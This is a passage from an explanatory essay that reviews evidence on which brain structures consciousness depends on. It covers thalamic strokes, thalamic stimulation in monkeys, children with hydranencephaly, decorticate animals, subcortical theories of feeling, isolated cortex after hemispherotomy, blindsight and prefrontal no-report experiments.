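Edlow's team regards the ventral tegmental area, a nucleus in the midbrain, as a hub of this network. Li, Curley and colleagues had already found that it is strongly connected to the default mode network (*Mapping the subcortical connectivity of the human default mode network*, 2021). Edlow's team has started a trial to test whether stimulating the area can restore consciousness after a head injury (NIH, *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain*, 2024). But a well-connected area may still be dispensable. Cats and rats slept less after experimenters destroyed neurons in and around this one. Stimulating it might still help patients, since a structure can promote wakefulness without being necessary for it.

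### Strokes in the thalamus

For decades, textbooks taught that the arousal signal reaches the cortex through the thalamus. Hindman, Bowren and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem*, tested this using the records of patients with thalamic strokes. According to University of Iowa's *Study in patients challenges old pathway, suggests better targets for treating coma* (2018), four of the 33 patients had fallen into coma or stupor (a state from which only vigorous stimulation rouses the patient). All four had damage that extended into the brainstem, and none of the patients with damage only to the thalamus was so badly affected.

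In *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 15 years of records from a Finnish hospital. They found nine patients in coma or stupor after a stroke involving the thalamus. Five recovered when doctors removed the clot, although part of the thalamus was permanently damaged. In the four who did not recover, the damage reached the brainstem. Among 500 other stroke patients who had stayed conscious, 22 had purely thalamic strokes, and only one of those was drowsy.

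These two studies together contain only eight lasting or severe cases, and some clinicians read the evidence differently. In some people, a single vessel, the artery of Percheron, supplies the middle of the thalamus on both sides, so one clot can damage both halves. Toker and Monti cite scans suggesting that such strokes can cause coma even when they spare the midbrain. *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a study of 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose, concludes that damage to the brainstem and thalamus together is both necessary and sufficient for coma. That conclusion is too strong. The study showed that combined damage predicts coma best, which is unsurprising because the same arteries feed both structures. Parvizi and Damasio's four patients with damage confined to the pons are also evidence that damage to both is not necessary.

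Much of the disagreement may arise because studies count different degrees of lost arousal. In *Frequency, clinical presentation and outcome of vigilance impairment in patients*, Fritsch reports reduced alertness in 92.0% of patients with strokes on both sides of the thalamus, near its midline, and 21.4% of those with strokes on one side. Reduced alertness includes drowsiness, which is much milder than coma. Animals can lose far more of the thalamus than most stroke patients do and still wake up. Cats that had lost nearly all of it were awake and moving within one to three days, though their EEG took at least ten days to look normal. Rats with similarly extensive damage slept and woke for normal amounts of time.

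So the thalamus helps to keep a person alert, but an animal can be awake with very little of it, and a human probably can too. None of these studies tested whether the cats, rats or patients had any experience while awake. Jaakkola and colleagues say that they measured arousal, and that the thalamus may still matter for awareness.

### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

Redinbaugh and colleagues also tried to wake their macaques by stimulating the thalamus. They kept each monkey under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours with either isoflurane or propofol. They passed current through an electrode with 16 contacts, spaced 0.2 mm apart to span the central lateral nucleus from top to bottom. They scored the monkey's arousal before, during and after each of 261 periods of stimulation, using a scale like the ones doctors use with patients.

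The researchers compared pulses at 2, 10, 50 and 200 Hz, and only 50 Hz reliably worked. That is close to the rate at which some neurons in the nucleus fire when a monkey is awake. Of 226 stimulations at 50 Hz, 55 scored high enough to meet the researchers' threshold for waking the animal. These averaged 4.7, compared with 0.8 for the others, and clustered near the centre of the nucleus. The monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out and pulled away from a toe pinch while still receiving the anaesthetic. Activity in the deep layers of the parietal cortex increased, and the frontal and parietal areas again fluctuated in step at some of the frequencies typical of wakefulness. These effects generally faded within moments of the current stopping.

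The monkeys behaved as if awake, which is good but indirect evidence that they were conscious. Tasserie's team looked for a sign that depends less on movement. When they stimulated the central thalamus of macaques under propofol, the monkeys' brains again responded to breaks in a pattern of sounds, a response that researchers associate with awareness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that stimulating another part of the thalamus had no comparable effect. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that the team had no sound-test recordings for that second site, so the comparison holds only for behaviour.

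Some kinds of stimulation can instead reduce consciousness. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) stimulated the same nucleus in macaques for this purpose in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes an awake primate that had episodes resembling absence seizures, the brief blank spells of some people with epilepsy, when researchers stimulated the nucleus at certain frequencies. Evidence that stimulation can both wake animals and reduce their consciousness supports a causal role for the nucleus more strongly than evidence of waking alone.

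Redinbaugh and colleagues argue that their results point to "minimal and sufficient mechanisms" for consciousness. But the stimulation was sufficient only in a brain whose cortex and brainstem were drugged but intact. The results also cannot show that the nucleus is necessary, because stimulating many other brain regions, or even nerves outside the brain, can have a similar arousing effect.

### The thalamus when people see something faint

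All of this concerns the level of consciousness. Other experiments test whether the thalamus also affects what people are conscious of. Researchers can repeatedly show a person the same image, so faint that the person sees it only about half the time, and compare brain activity when the person sees it and when they miss it.

Zepeng Fang, Yuanyuan Dang and colleagues did this in a study that first appeared as *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception* and then, in 2025, in *Science*. Their five patients already had electrodes deep in the brain as part of an experimental treatment for severe headaches, and signalled with eye movements whether they had seen the image. When they had seen it, activity in the intralaminar and medial thalamus changed earlier and more strongly than in the prefrontal cortex. The two regions also synchronised as the patients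 became aware of the image, which Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* presents as a sign that the thalamus acts as a gate.

The timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness of the image starts in the prefrontal cortex. But it doesn't show that awareness starts in the thalamus, since the thalamus and prefrontal cortex could both be responding to earlier activity elsewhere, for example in the visual cortex. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* adds that doctors had placed the electrodes where the treatment required, so the recordings may have missed relevant areas. Because the patients had to report what they saw, some of the difference may also reflect the decision to report. Alertness could contribute too, because patients miss more faint images when their attention lapses. According to The Psychologist,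 the researchers think that the cortex supplies much of the richness of human experience.

### Switching experience on or producing it

A brainstem stroke kills both the cells in the damaged area and the fibres passing through it, so a resulting coma could be caused by either loss. Early in the twentieth century, an epidemic of encephalitis lethargica left some patients sleeping for weeks or months, and Constantin von Economo found damage at the back of their hypothalamus. When experimenters later killed only the cell bodies in this area in animals, sparing the fibres, the sleepiness was temporary, which suggests that fibre damage may have contributed to the patients' long sleep. Jaakkola and colleagues similarly suspect that the most important damage in their comatose patients was to fibres rising through the midbrain. If so, these patients' cortex may still have been able to use a signal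 that no longer reached it.

After the midbrain is severed, the forebrain can recover some wakeful activity without signals from below the cut. In cats with such cuts, electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain made the EEG look awake again. Some animals gradually regained a wake-like EEG and a daily rhythm over the month after the cut without stimulation.

People who survive a coma-causing brainstem stroke often wake up over a similar period, but their recovery is a less clear test because a stroke rarely cuts every fibre. According to *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, recovery is possible as long as enough fibres survive to reactivate the cortex. Attempts to supply the missing input artificially have had mixed results. Redinbaugh and colleagues cite a minimally conscious patient who became more responsive with stimulation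 of the central thalamus. But in 2018 Aaron Boes, a researcher on the Iowa stroke study, said such treatment had generally had little success and proposed the hypothalamus or basal forebrain as better targets.

The animal results favour the view that the brainstem is an enabling condition. A crude electric current carries none of the detailed patterns that brainstem neurons produce, so it would be a poor substitute if those patterns were part of experience. However, the evidence from the severed brains consists of EEG, which can mislead. People given moderate doses of the drug atropine have a slowed EEG but can still hold a conversation, so a wake-like EEG in a cat may be equally poor evidence that the cat feels anything. These experiments also don't rule out the more radical claim that the brainstem itself generates experience, because the brainstem below the cut was still alive.

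### Awake without signs of awareness

Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times, so if even one of them has no experience, arousal is not enough for consciousness. Any particular patient might be covertly conscious, but some probably feel nothing, because many have lost most of their working cortex or the connections within it. That conclusion depends partly on whether such extensive damage ends experience, which is disputed.

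*The Vegetative State and Stem Cells* reports that in autopsies of these patients, widespread death of neurons in the thalamus is the common finding after both head injury and lack of oxygen, but widespread death of neurons in the cortex is not always present. The patients had periods of wakefulness despite severe thalamic damage, as expected from the stroke studies. Their lack of apparent awareness could mean that awareness depends on the thalamus more than arousal does. It could also be due to torn connections between cortical areas, which often accompany the thalamic damage.

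Toker and Monti favour Nicholas Schiff's mesocircuit hypothesis. Neurons in the central thalamus connect with so much of the brain that widespread injury deprives them of more input than other cells. As these neurons become less active, they stop exciting the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The striatum normally inhibits a neighbouring structure, the globus pallidus, which in turn inhibits the thalamus. Without inhibition from the striatum, the globus pallidus suppresses the thalamus further, and the circuit stays shut down.

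This would explain why zolpidem, a sleeping pill, makes a few patients more responsive, since the drug is thought to reduce activity in the globus pallidus. Brain scans of these patients show renewed activity in the prefrontal cortex. However, in patients with disorders of consciousness, a lower perturbational complexity index was associated with shrinkage of the globus pallidus but not of the thalamus, which suggests that the thalamus is not the only structure that matters.

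## Whether experience needs a cerebral cortex

Most researchers think that the brainstem keeps the cortex awake and that the cortex, perhaps together with the thalamus, produces experience. A minority think structures below the cortex can produce simple feelings, such as pain, hunger or fear, without it. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a 2020 review, few people who study human consciousness hold this view, but current evidence does not rule it out.

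The minority also think the cortex is important. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who revived the idea in 2007, calls everything that makes our world rich "a gift of the cortex" in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* (2026). The dispute is about whether any experience would remain without the cortex.

### Children with hydranencephaly

Children with hydranencephaly are born without most of their cerebral cortex and have fluid in its place. Their brainstem is usually intact. Doctors commonly expect them to remain in a vegetative state for life.

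*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) discusses four children whom Alan Shewmon and colleagues described in 1999. Neurologists had been completely certain that all four would remain in a permanent vegetative state, but caregivers who had bonded with the children gave them a fairly normal upbringing. Between them, the children played with toys and told them apart, preferred some kinds of music to others, grew anxious around strangers, and seemed to grasp that an object still exists when it is out of sight. They also showed a basic form of empathy. Shewmon's team argued that the usual prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone believes to be unaware gets little of the company and stimulation that development requires.

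Merker spent a week at Disney World in 2004 with five families of children with hydranencephaly. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to what happened around them, and he could not believe that they felt nothing. In a survey of more than 100 caregivers, 91% said the child recognised family members, and the same proportion said the child did not show where a pain was. These mixed answers make the survey more credible, since caregivers who just wanted to see a responsive child would probably have said the child did both.

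The four children Shewmon described all had small remnants of cortex, in varying amounts. Most children with hydranencephaly keep some, usually at the back or the front of the brain. Coppola replies that this tissue is highly abnormal and may not work. But it might still contribute something, and nobody knows how little cortex would be enough for a simple feeling.

A child with no cortex at all would be better evidence. Coppola knows of one modern case, a three-year-old girl whose scans showed none. She recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried, and played with her mother in a way her doctors thought partly intentional. She seemed to feel pain but not to know where it came from. Much of this account rests on what the doctors told Coppola privately, and a scan can miss a small remnant. The anatomy is most certain in an older case, where an examination after death reportedly found no neocortex,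 the layered tissue that makes up nearly all of the human cortex. That patient showed some of the weakest signs of feeling. The patient could learn simple associations and turned away in apparent discomfort, but was otherwise in a vegetative state.

The children may also behave this way without feeling anything. A smile or a cry could be an automatic reaction, like pulling a hand away from a hot stove before the pain starts. Coppola accepts this possibility but points out that doctors rely on behaviour in every other patient who cannot speak. An adult with a brain injury who recognised people and played with objects would count as at least minimally conscious. It is fair to ask for consistency, but researchers have checked the behavioural signs against the reports of people who had a cortex, so the signs may be less reliable in people without one.

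Some doctors have made the opposite mistake of judging consciousness by anatomy alone. One report describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly who groaned and looked joyful when she heard music. The author compared her to a minimally conscious patient, but kept to a diagnosis of vegetative state and wrote that "in absence of cerebral hemispheres there can be no consciousness". If doctors reason this way, no patient could count as evidence against the assumption that consciousness requires cerebral hemispheres.

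### Animals whose cortex was removed

Experimenters can remove an animal's cortex and check after its death how much they took out. Rats without a cortex mate, groom themselves, look after their young and learn simple associations, and they play almost the same way intact rats do. They are worse at hoarding food and at skilled movements. Cats whose cortex is removed soon after birth are indistinguishable from other cats for the first month. They later play, mate and care for kittens, although their social behaviour becomes increasingly unusual.

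A brain that grows up without a cortex may adapt to its absence, but such adaptation cannot explain all of the behaviour seen without one, at least in rats and cats. Animals that lose their cortex as adults do worse at some things, including maternal care, than those that lose it at birth, but Coppola finds the two groups surprisingly similar overall. Animals operated on as adults still appeared afraid or angry, and some sought human company, though signs of joy mostly disappeared.

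People may depend on their cortex much more than rats do. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues argued in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* (2007) that someone without a neocortex could still feel "pure pain" or "pure fear". But they accepted the general view that an adult who lost the entire neocortex would fall into a vegetative state, and suggested that a person in that state might have these feelings.

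Monkeys would be a closer comparison, but the evidence is thin and old. In 1914, Karplus and Kreidl reported on seven monkeys that survived for more than a day after losing first one hemisphere and then the other. One lived for 26 days before dying of dysentery, and in that time it walked, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call. Another moved around its whole cage and made normal-sounding calls, but its face had strikingly little expression. Autopsies found small remnants of cortex in some of the animals. Travis and Woolsey later removed the entire neocortex of two adult macaques, one of which could stand up and walk unaided. None of these monkeys had the chance to recover fully. Walking and startling are also weaker signs of feeling than a rat's play.

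No disease destroys an adult's whole cortex and nothing else, so hospital patients cannot provide the missing human case. Textbooks list widespread destruction of the cortex as a cause of coma, but when Coppola looked into the reported cases, the cause was usually a metabolic failure or a poison, which could have harmed the deeper structures too.

Even a case in which an adult lost only the cortex would be hard to interpret, because losing cortex can disrupt a healthy brainstem. Animals with damage to the visual cortex lose much of their response to things they would normally see. In the Sprague effect, some of that response returns after further damage to the superior colliculi, a pair of visual centres at the top of the brainstem. The usual explanation is that the first injury upset the balance of activity in the brainstem and so suppressed the brainstem's own visual processing. Similarly,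 an adult who lost the cortex and stopped showing any feeling might still have a brainstem that could produce feelings if it were working normally.

### The argument from feeling

Merker's theory is that simple experience arises in the upper brainstem, where information about what is happening around the animal, what the animal needs, and what it could do next is combined. This information has to come together somewhere because an animal can do only one main thing at a time. On this theory, in animals with a cortex, the cortex sends its far more detailed results down to the same part of the brainstem, which acts as a bottleneck. Supporters say this would explain why people experience a single, fairly simple scene even though their brains process an enormous amount of information.

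Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks consciousness researchers made a mistake by concentrating on vision, which the brain can process unconsciously. He starts with feelings instead, because he thinks nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. An animal that is hungry, tired and frightened must keep deciding which need is most urgent, and he argues that feelings evolved to guide that choice.

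Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, propose that two neighbouring systems in the upper brainstem are enough for simple feelings. The arousal system keeps the animal awake. The periaqueductal gray, a column of cells around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, makes the waking state feel good or bad. It receives signals about injury and the state of the body and connects with the regions that control heart rate and pain. Stimulating it typically makes an animal flee or freeze, depending on the part stimulated. If the proposal is right, a fetus may have simple feelings in the last third of pregnancy, well before its cortex matures. Solms also thinks there is a case that fish, amphibians and reptiles have feelings, since their brainstems have a similar basic plan.

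The best evidence that the periaqueductal gray has a role in experience comes from injuries. Large injuries to both sides of it removed nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several species of mammal and in a few people. More limited injuries can leave an animal awake with a blank stare and no emotional expression. However, the periaqueductal gray also helps produce cries, flight and freezing, so an animal without it might still feel fear but be unable to show it, much as a locked-in patient is conscious but cannot move.

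Coppola adds evidence from electrical stimulation. Stimulating deep brain structures has caused symptoms of severe depression in one patient and intense pleasure in others. By contrast, a review of 1,537 cortical stimulations in 67 patients found that people often noticed something when the current reached a sensory area, but rarely when it reached the prefrontal cortex or the inner surface near the back of the brain. But all of these patients had a cortex, so a deep electrode may have produced a feeling by changing cortical activity. Stimulating the thalamus changed cortical activity in anaesthetised monkeys.

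The surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reached a similar view from hundreds of operations on patients under local anaesthetic. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* recounts their finding that removing large areas of cortex, even a whole hemisphere, deprived patients of "certain forms of information" but left them conscious. They concluded that consciousness depended on a central system in the upper brainstem. But every patient kept a good deal of cortex, so the operations don't show that people can be conscious without any.

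Matthias Michel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks even seeing a dim light requires something like a cortex. He points to blindsight, in which people with a damaged visual cortex respond to things they insist they cannot see. If subcortical structures can guide a response to an unseen object, they might also make a child laugh or cry without any feeling. Solms says we have the same evidence that these children feel things as we have for dogs and cats. But dogs and cats have a cortex, and Michel relies on that similarity to humans when he attributes consciousness to other mammals.

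Blindsight does not settle whether experience needs a cortex, because the person who denies seeing anything still has most of their cortex. Researchers can learn from the denial what that person can report, but not what a brainstem might experience working alone.

The disagreement depends on Solms's claim that feelings are always conscious. If "feeling" means a conscious state, the claim is true by definition, but it remains open whether these children have feelings. They clearly do if the word means a state that makes an animal approach or avoid things, but then those feelings might not be conscious. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms asks whether children and animals without a cortex show only "blank" wakefulness or whether there is something it is like to be them. Their behaviour fits his view that there is, but no test yet rules out blank wakefulness.

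### Pain and the 2026 brainstem hypothesis

In 2026, Marshall Devor of the Hebrew University and Mark Baron of Harvard Medical School proposed another version of the subcortical view in the journal *The Neuroscientist*. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, they distinguish awareness of particular things from raw sentience, the sense of being present that remains when people close their eyes and cover their ears. They propose that an ancient structure in the brainstem computes raw sentience and also controls what gets attention. In *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022), they had suggested that the cortex evolved to supply detailed information to an existing generator of consciousness.

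Their main example is pain, which they contrast with the other senses, as Starr (2026) describes in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*. Stimulating the visual cortex can make people see flashes, and stimulating the auditory cortex can make them hear sounds. But stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain, even in areas that are active when people are hurt. Epileptic seizures that begin in the cortex also seldom start with pain, though they often start with other sensations. And a patient described in 2015 could still feel pain despite extensive damage to the areas that many researchers believed processed it.

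These findings make it unlikely that pain depends on one small patch of cortex, as some visual experiences may. They are weaker evidence that pain does not depend on the cortex at all. Pain might need several areas to be active together in a pattern that a single electrode cannot reproduce. The 2015 patient also had other areas of cortex that could have been enough to produce pain. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, defends the more common view that people feel pain when the thalamus and cortex interact.

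Devor and Baron's other main argument comes from an experiment on rats that Devor led in 2001. *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) reviews it and the work that followed. The researchers injected small amounts of the anaesthetic pentobarbital through thin implanted tubes at points throughout the brain. The drug acted as a general anaesthetic at only one small site, which has one half on each side of the brainstem. The rats went limp and stopped responding to pain, and their EEG resembled sleep. Injections that missed the site by less than a millimetre did nothing. In later experiments, 10 nanolitres on one side was sometimes enough, a dose that could have reached only about 1,900 neurons.

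A drug acting on so few cells can evidently shut down an animal's responses. But if those cells produced experience, destroying them should end it, and rats did not fall into a coma when the researchers destroyed the site. They spent more time awake than before, and lost the reflex to turn upright only at nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol. Baron and Devor stress that the site is not a "center of consciousness". They think that the drug frees certain neurons there from inhibition, and that these neurons then suppress activity across the cortex through the thalamus and other relays. That suppression would make a rat lose consciousness even if the cortex produced its experience, so the experiment does not favour the brainstem over the cortex.

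It is also unclear whether the rats felt anything. Their EEG alternated between slow waves and a pattern like that of REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. Another group reproduced the effect with barbiturates but not with propofol, though Baron and Devor say propofol has worked consistently in their own laboratory.

A better test may come from focused ultrasound, which can change activity deep in the brain without surgery. Michel and Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist who disagrees with him about where consciousness arises, have written a paper on its possible uses. Michel told Scientific American that he would be impressed if stimulating structures below the cortex restored pain in someone who could no longer feel it because of cortical damage. Unlike a child with hydranencephaly, that person could describe the pain. Researchers would still need to check that the stimulation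 had not worked through the undamaged part of the cortex.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Epilepsy surgery provides the reverse case, in which a large area of living cortex has no connection to the brainstem or thalamus. Some children have severe seizures that start in a diseased part of the cortex and do not respond to drugs. In a hemispherotomy, a surgeon cuts the fibres that join this cortex to the other hemisphere and to the structures below, so that the seizures cannot spread. The disconnected part, which can be a single lobe or a whole hemisphere, stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. It receives no input from the outside world, except possibly smell, and it cannot move any part of the body.

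After the operation, the child remains conscious with the other hemisphere and can describe those experiences, but has no access to the isolated cortex. In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini raised the possibility that this cortex might have experiences of its own, perhaps like dreams, which would make it an "island of awareness".

Early brain scans gave only weak evidence that a disconnected hemisphere has experiences. When people rest in an fMRI scanner, activity rises and falls together in certain groups of brain areas, called networks. In a study of two children, these networks persisted in the disconnected hemisphere, although its blood flow had fallen. A computer program trained to distinguish states of consciousness matched the pattern to that of minimally conscious patients. A larger study found all the usual networks, including the default mode network, though they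 were less distinct from one another. The evidence is weak because such networks can also persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

Colombo and colleagues used EEG instead, which can detect slow waves. They chose ten children with recordings from before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children, and a large area at the side and back of one hemisphere in the other three. The second recording took place between seven months and almost three years after the operation. The children were awake both times, and the researchers analysed only stretches without epileptic activity.

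After surgery, slow waves in the disconnected cortex became stronger in all ten children. The spectral exponent, which falls as slow activity takes up a larger share of the EEG, also fell in all ten. Neither measure changed significantly in the connected hemisphere. The researchers compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children recorded both awake and asleep. Before surgery, the diseased cortex had values between those of wakefulness and light sleep. Afterwards, its values were typical of deeper sleep, while those of the connected hemisphere were still typical of wakefulness.

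The comparison with the same cortex before surgery is important because the tissue was already abnormal. Disease alone would not explain why every child's EEG changed in the same direction after the operation. However, the isolated cortex's activity differed from ordinary deep sleep. Its slow waves were weaker than those of healthy children in deep sleep, and it lacked sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates.

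Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that slow waves do not always mean unconsciousness, so the inference that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness is provisional. A sleeper with slow waves can describe any experience after waking, but the isolated cortex can never report one.

Even if the isolated cortex feels nothing, both sides of the dispute can explain why. On Merker's and Solms's view, the surgeon has cut the cortex off from the structures that generate feeling. On the standard view, the cortex could generate experience but has lost the input that keeps it awake. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by restoring wakeful activity to isolated cortex without reconnecting it, for example by supplying the neuromodulators it normally gets from the brainstem. If the cortex then produced as complex a response to a magnetic pulse as an awake brain does, that would give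 the standard view some support.

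## Which parts of the cortex matter, and the case of the cerebellum

Unlike disconnected cortex, people who have lost part of the brain, sometimes a large part, can often describe what they experience.

### Losing the cerebellum, a hemisphere or the link between hemispheres

The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A few people are born with almost none of it, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Scans usually show small remnants. The case study *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* points out that many people with the condition die young, so doctors have little information about how the survivors live. The patient it describes also had a malformed cortex, so it is hard to tell which of their difficulties came from the missing cerebellum.

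In every well-studied case, these people had trouble with movement, such as walking late or slurring their speech, and with thinking, such as learning to talk late or doing badly at school. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, uses the word "neuromyth" for the popular story that some of them grow up with no problems at all. One woman was 24 when doctors in China discovered that she had no cerebellum. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, but she was married with a daughter, and she had come to the hospital complaining of dizziness and nausea, which are experiences.

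A person can be conscious with almost no cerebellum, although it contributes a lot to what they can do. The usual explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many small circuits that work side by side and exchange few signals, whereas areas of the cortex are densely connected in both directions. This explanation fits nearly every theory that places consciousness in the cortex, so such cases don't help anyone choose between those theories.

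People can also live with one cerebral hemisphere. After surgeons remove or disconnect the other one to stop severe seizures, patients lose sight in the opposite half of the visual field and fine control of the opposite hand. Most children walk again, and many who lose the left hemisphere early learn to speak with the right. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually lose most of their speech. All of these patients remain conscious, so consciousness doesn't require either hemisphere in particular. It may still require at least one, since either could be enough to support it.

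In a less drastic operation for epilepsy, the surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. When the researchers flashed a picture of a spoon in the left half of the visual field, a patient would typically report seeing nothing, but could then reach behind a screen with the left hand and pick out a spoon.

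Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own consciousness. Others think that the patient remains one conscious person whose perception is split. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate, by speaking or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, although they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. On either view these patients are plainly conscious, so experience does not need the corpus callosum, though a single unified experience might.

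### Blindsight

Damage to a much smaller area can affect experience more strikingly. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz studied a man known as D.B., whose surgeon had removed most of the primary visual cortex on the right side. D.B. said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess, he pointed accurately to lights there and could usually tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. Another patient, T.N., lost the primary visual cortex on both sides to strokes and later walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

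These men lost one kind of conscious content, but they were as awake as anyone else and could hear, feel pain and talk about their blindness. So an adult human probably needs the primary visual cortex for ordinary seeing, but not for being conscious. Even for seeing, it may only pass on signals that other areas need, as the retina does.

Blindsight may not be entirely blind. Some patients say they sense that something moved. People also differ in how sure they must be before they say they saw something, a problem that *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026) raises for all research that relies on such reports. A patient with a faint and unfamiliar impression might therefore say they saw nothing.

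### The front and the back of the cortex

Researchers have argued for years about whether the prefrontal cortex is part of the basis of experience, as GNWT and many higher-order theories hold, or only helps people think and talk about their experiences. Supporters of IIT think the essential tissue is a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, which includes parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes.

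Most of the evidence from injuries suggests that experience depends more on the back of the cortex than on the front. Patients with damage at the back can lose the experience of colour or movement, or stop recognising faces. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front, mainly changes attention, planning and personality. In 1930, a surgeon removed large parts of both frontal lobes from a New York stockbroker who had a tumour. The man became boastful and childish and never went back to work, but he still talked about what he saw and heard.

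Electrical stimulation shows a similar pattern. Stimulating visual areas can make a patient see flashes or see a face become distorted, but stimulating the prefrontal cortex seldom causes anything the patient notices.

Those who think experience depends on the prefrontal cortex reply that the surgeons left some of it behind, as in the stockbroker's case. If many scattered prefrontal neurons can do the same job, a partial injury may have little effect. A weak current may also fail to produce an experience if neighboring neurons represent different things, because it will activate a meaningless mixture of them. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, since hardly anyone loses the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides without other damage.

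There is some positive evidence too. In his Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) describes an experiment that he and Antoine Del Cul ran on 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. They flashed a digit and, after a variable gap, a mask that made the digit harder to see. The patients needed a longer gap than healthy people to see the digit, and those with more damage near the front of the region tended to do worse. Even when the patients named the digits as accurately as healthy people did, they were less likely to say they had seen them.

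So the prefrontal cortex affects whether people see faint or brief things. But these patients did see the digits once the gap was long enough. Their damage was on only one side, so the prefrontal cortex may be necessary for experience or may merely improve attention.

Dehaene relies more heavily on recordings from single neurons in monkeys. In experiments like those of Nikos Logothetis, which show each eye a different image, about 20% of neurons in the earliest visual areas respond according to which image the monkey sees. The figure is about 90% in the inferior temporal cortex and between 60% and 90% in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In another experiment, researchers could tell from prefrontal neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures a monkey was looking at, even when five appeared within half a second. Brain scans average over far too many neurons to detect what individual neurons encode, which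 may be why they often find so little in the prefrontal cortex.

He also argues that activity at the back of the brain is a poor guide to experience. Visual neurons respond selectively to images during general anaesthesia, and a 2020 study by Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao found that face cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys carried information about faces the animals were not seeing. So activity in these cells is not always enough for experience, but these findings don't establish what else is needed. It could be a different kind of activity in the same area.

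### Taking away the report

The prefrontal cortex helps people judge and report what they have seen, so its activity in these experiments may be an after-effect of seeing.

In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues scanned people whose perception switched between two rival images. When they pressed a button at each switch, activity rose in frontal and parietal areas. When the researchers instead inferred the switches from eye movements and pupil size, so that nobody had to report anything, the frontal activity was much weaker. They concluded that these areas have more to do with introspection and reporting than with perception. Dehaene objects that the scanner may have missed weak signals, and that the researchers measured activity around the switches rather than activity specific to either image.

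Monkey experiments support his objection. Vishal Kapoor and colleagues showed monkeys patterns drifting up and down, and inferred which direction the animals saw from their involuntary eye movements. Prefrontal neurons switched on and off with the perceived direction, even though the monkeys did not have to respond. However, such studies typically use two extensively trained animals, and monkeys cannot describe what they saw.

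Michael Pitts, a psychologist at Reed College, developed a version for people that has three phases. In the first, volunteers work on a distracting task, and many fail to notice shapes in the background. The experimenter then asks about the shapes, so the volunteers notice them in the second phase but still have no reason to respond to them. In the third phase, their task is to respond to the shapes. Comparing the first two phases should isolate seeing, and comparing the last two should isolate how people use what they see.

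Experiments like this have changed opinion about the P3b, a large EEG wave that appears 300 milliseconds or more after an image. GNWT's supporters had treated it as a signature of consciousness, but it appears in the third phase and not in the second, when most people are aware of the shapes. In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) found that the P3b also disappeared with masked faces when volunteers did not have to report them. An earlier signal, about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the image, tracked awareness with or without a report.

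Dehaene now accepts that people can be conscious of something without a P3b. He argues that the earlier signal shows the sudden, all-or-nothing increase his theory predicts, which he calls "ignition". The earlier signal is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp, but that is weak evidence about where it comes from, since many sources inside the head can produce the same pattern on the scalp.

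The two sides also disagree about stability. If a conscious content settles into the workspace, a computer program trained to recognise it from brain activity at one moment should still recognise it a little later. Cohen and colleagues found this stability only when people gave reports. Dehaene cites a reanalysis he did with Pitts and others, which found it in three older experiments from about 200 milliseconds onwards whenever people were aware of the image.

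No-report experiments have their own critics. The philosopher Ned Block points out that people who see something may go on to think about it even if nobody asks them to, so removing the report does not remove all the after-effects. Hakwan Lau, who defends a higher-order theory, worries that removing the report could also seem to remove activity that belongs to experience, because people with no task pay less attention and may see the images less often. Without reports, experimenters also lose the simplest way to find out what a person saw.

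### The Cogitate experiment

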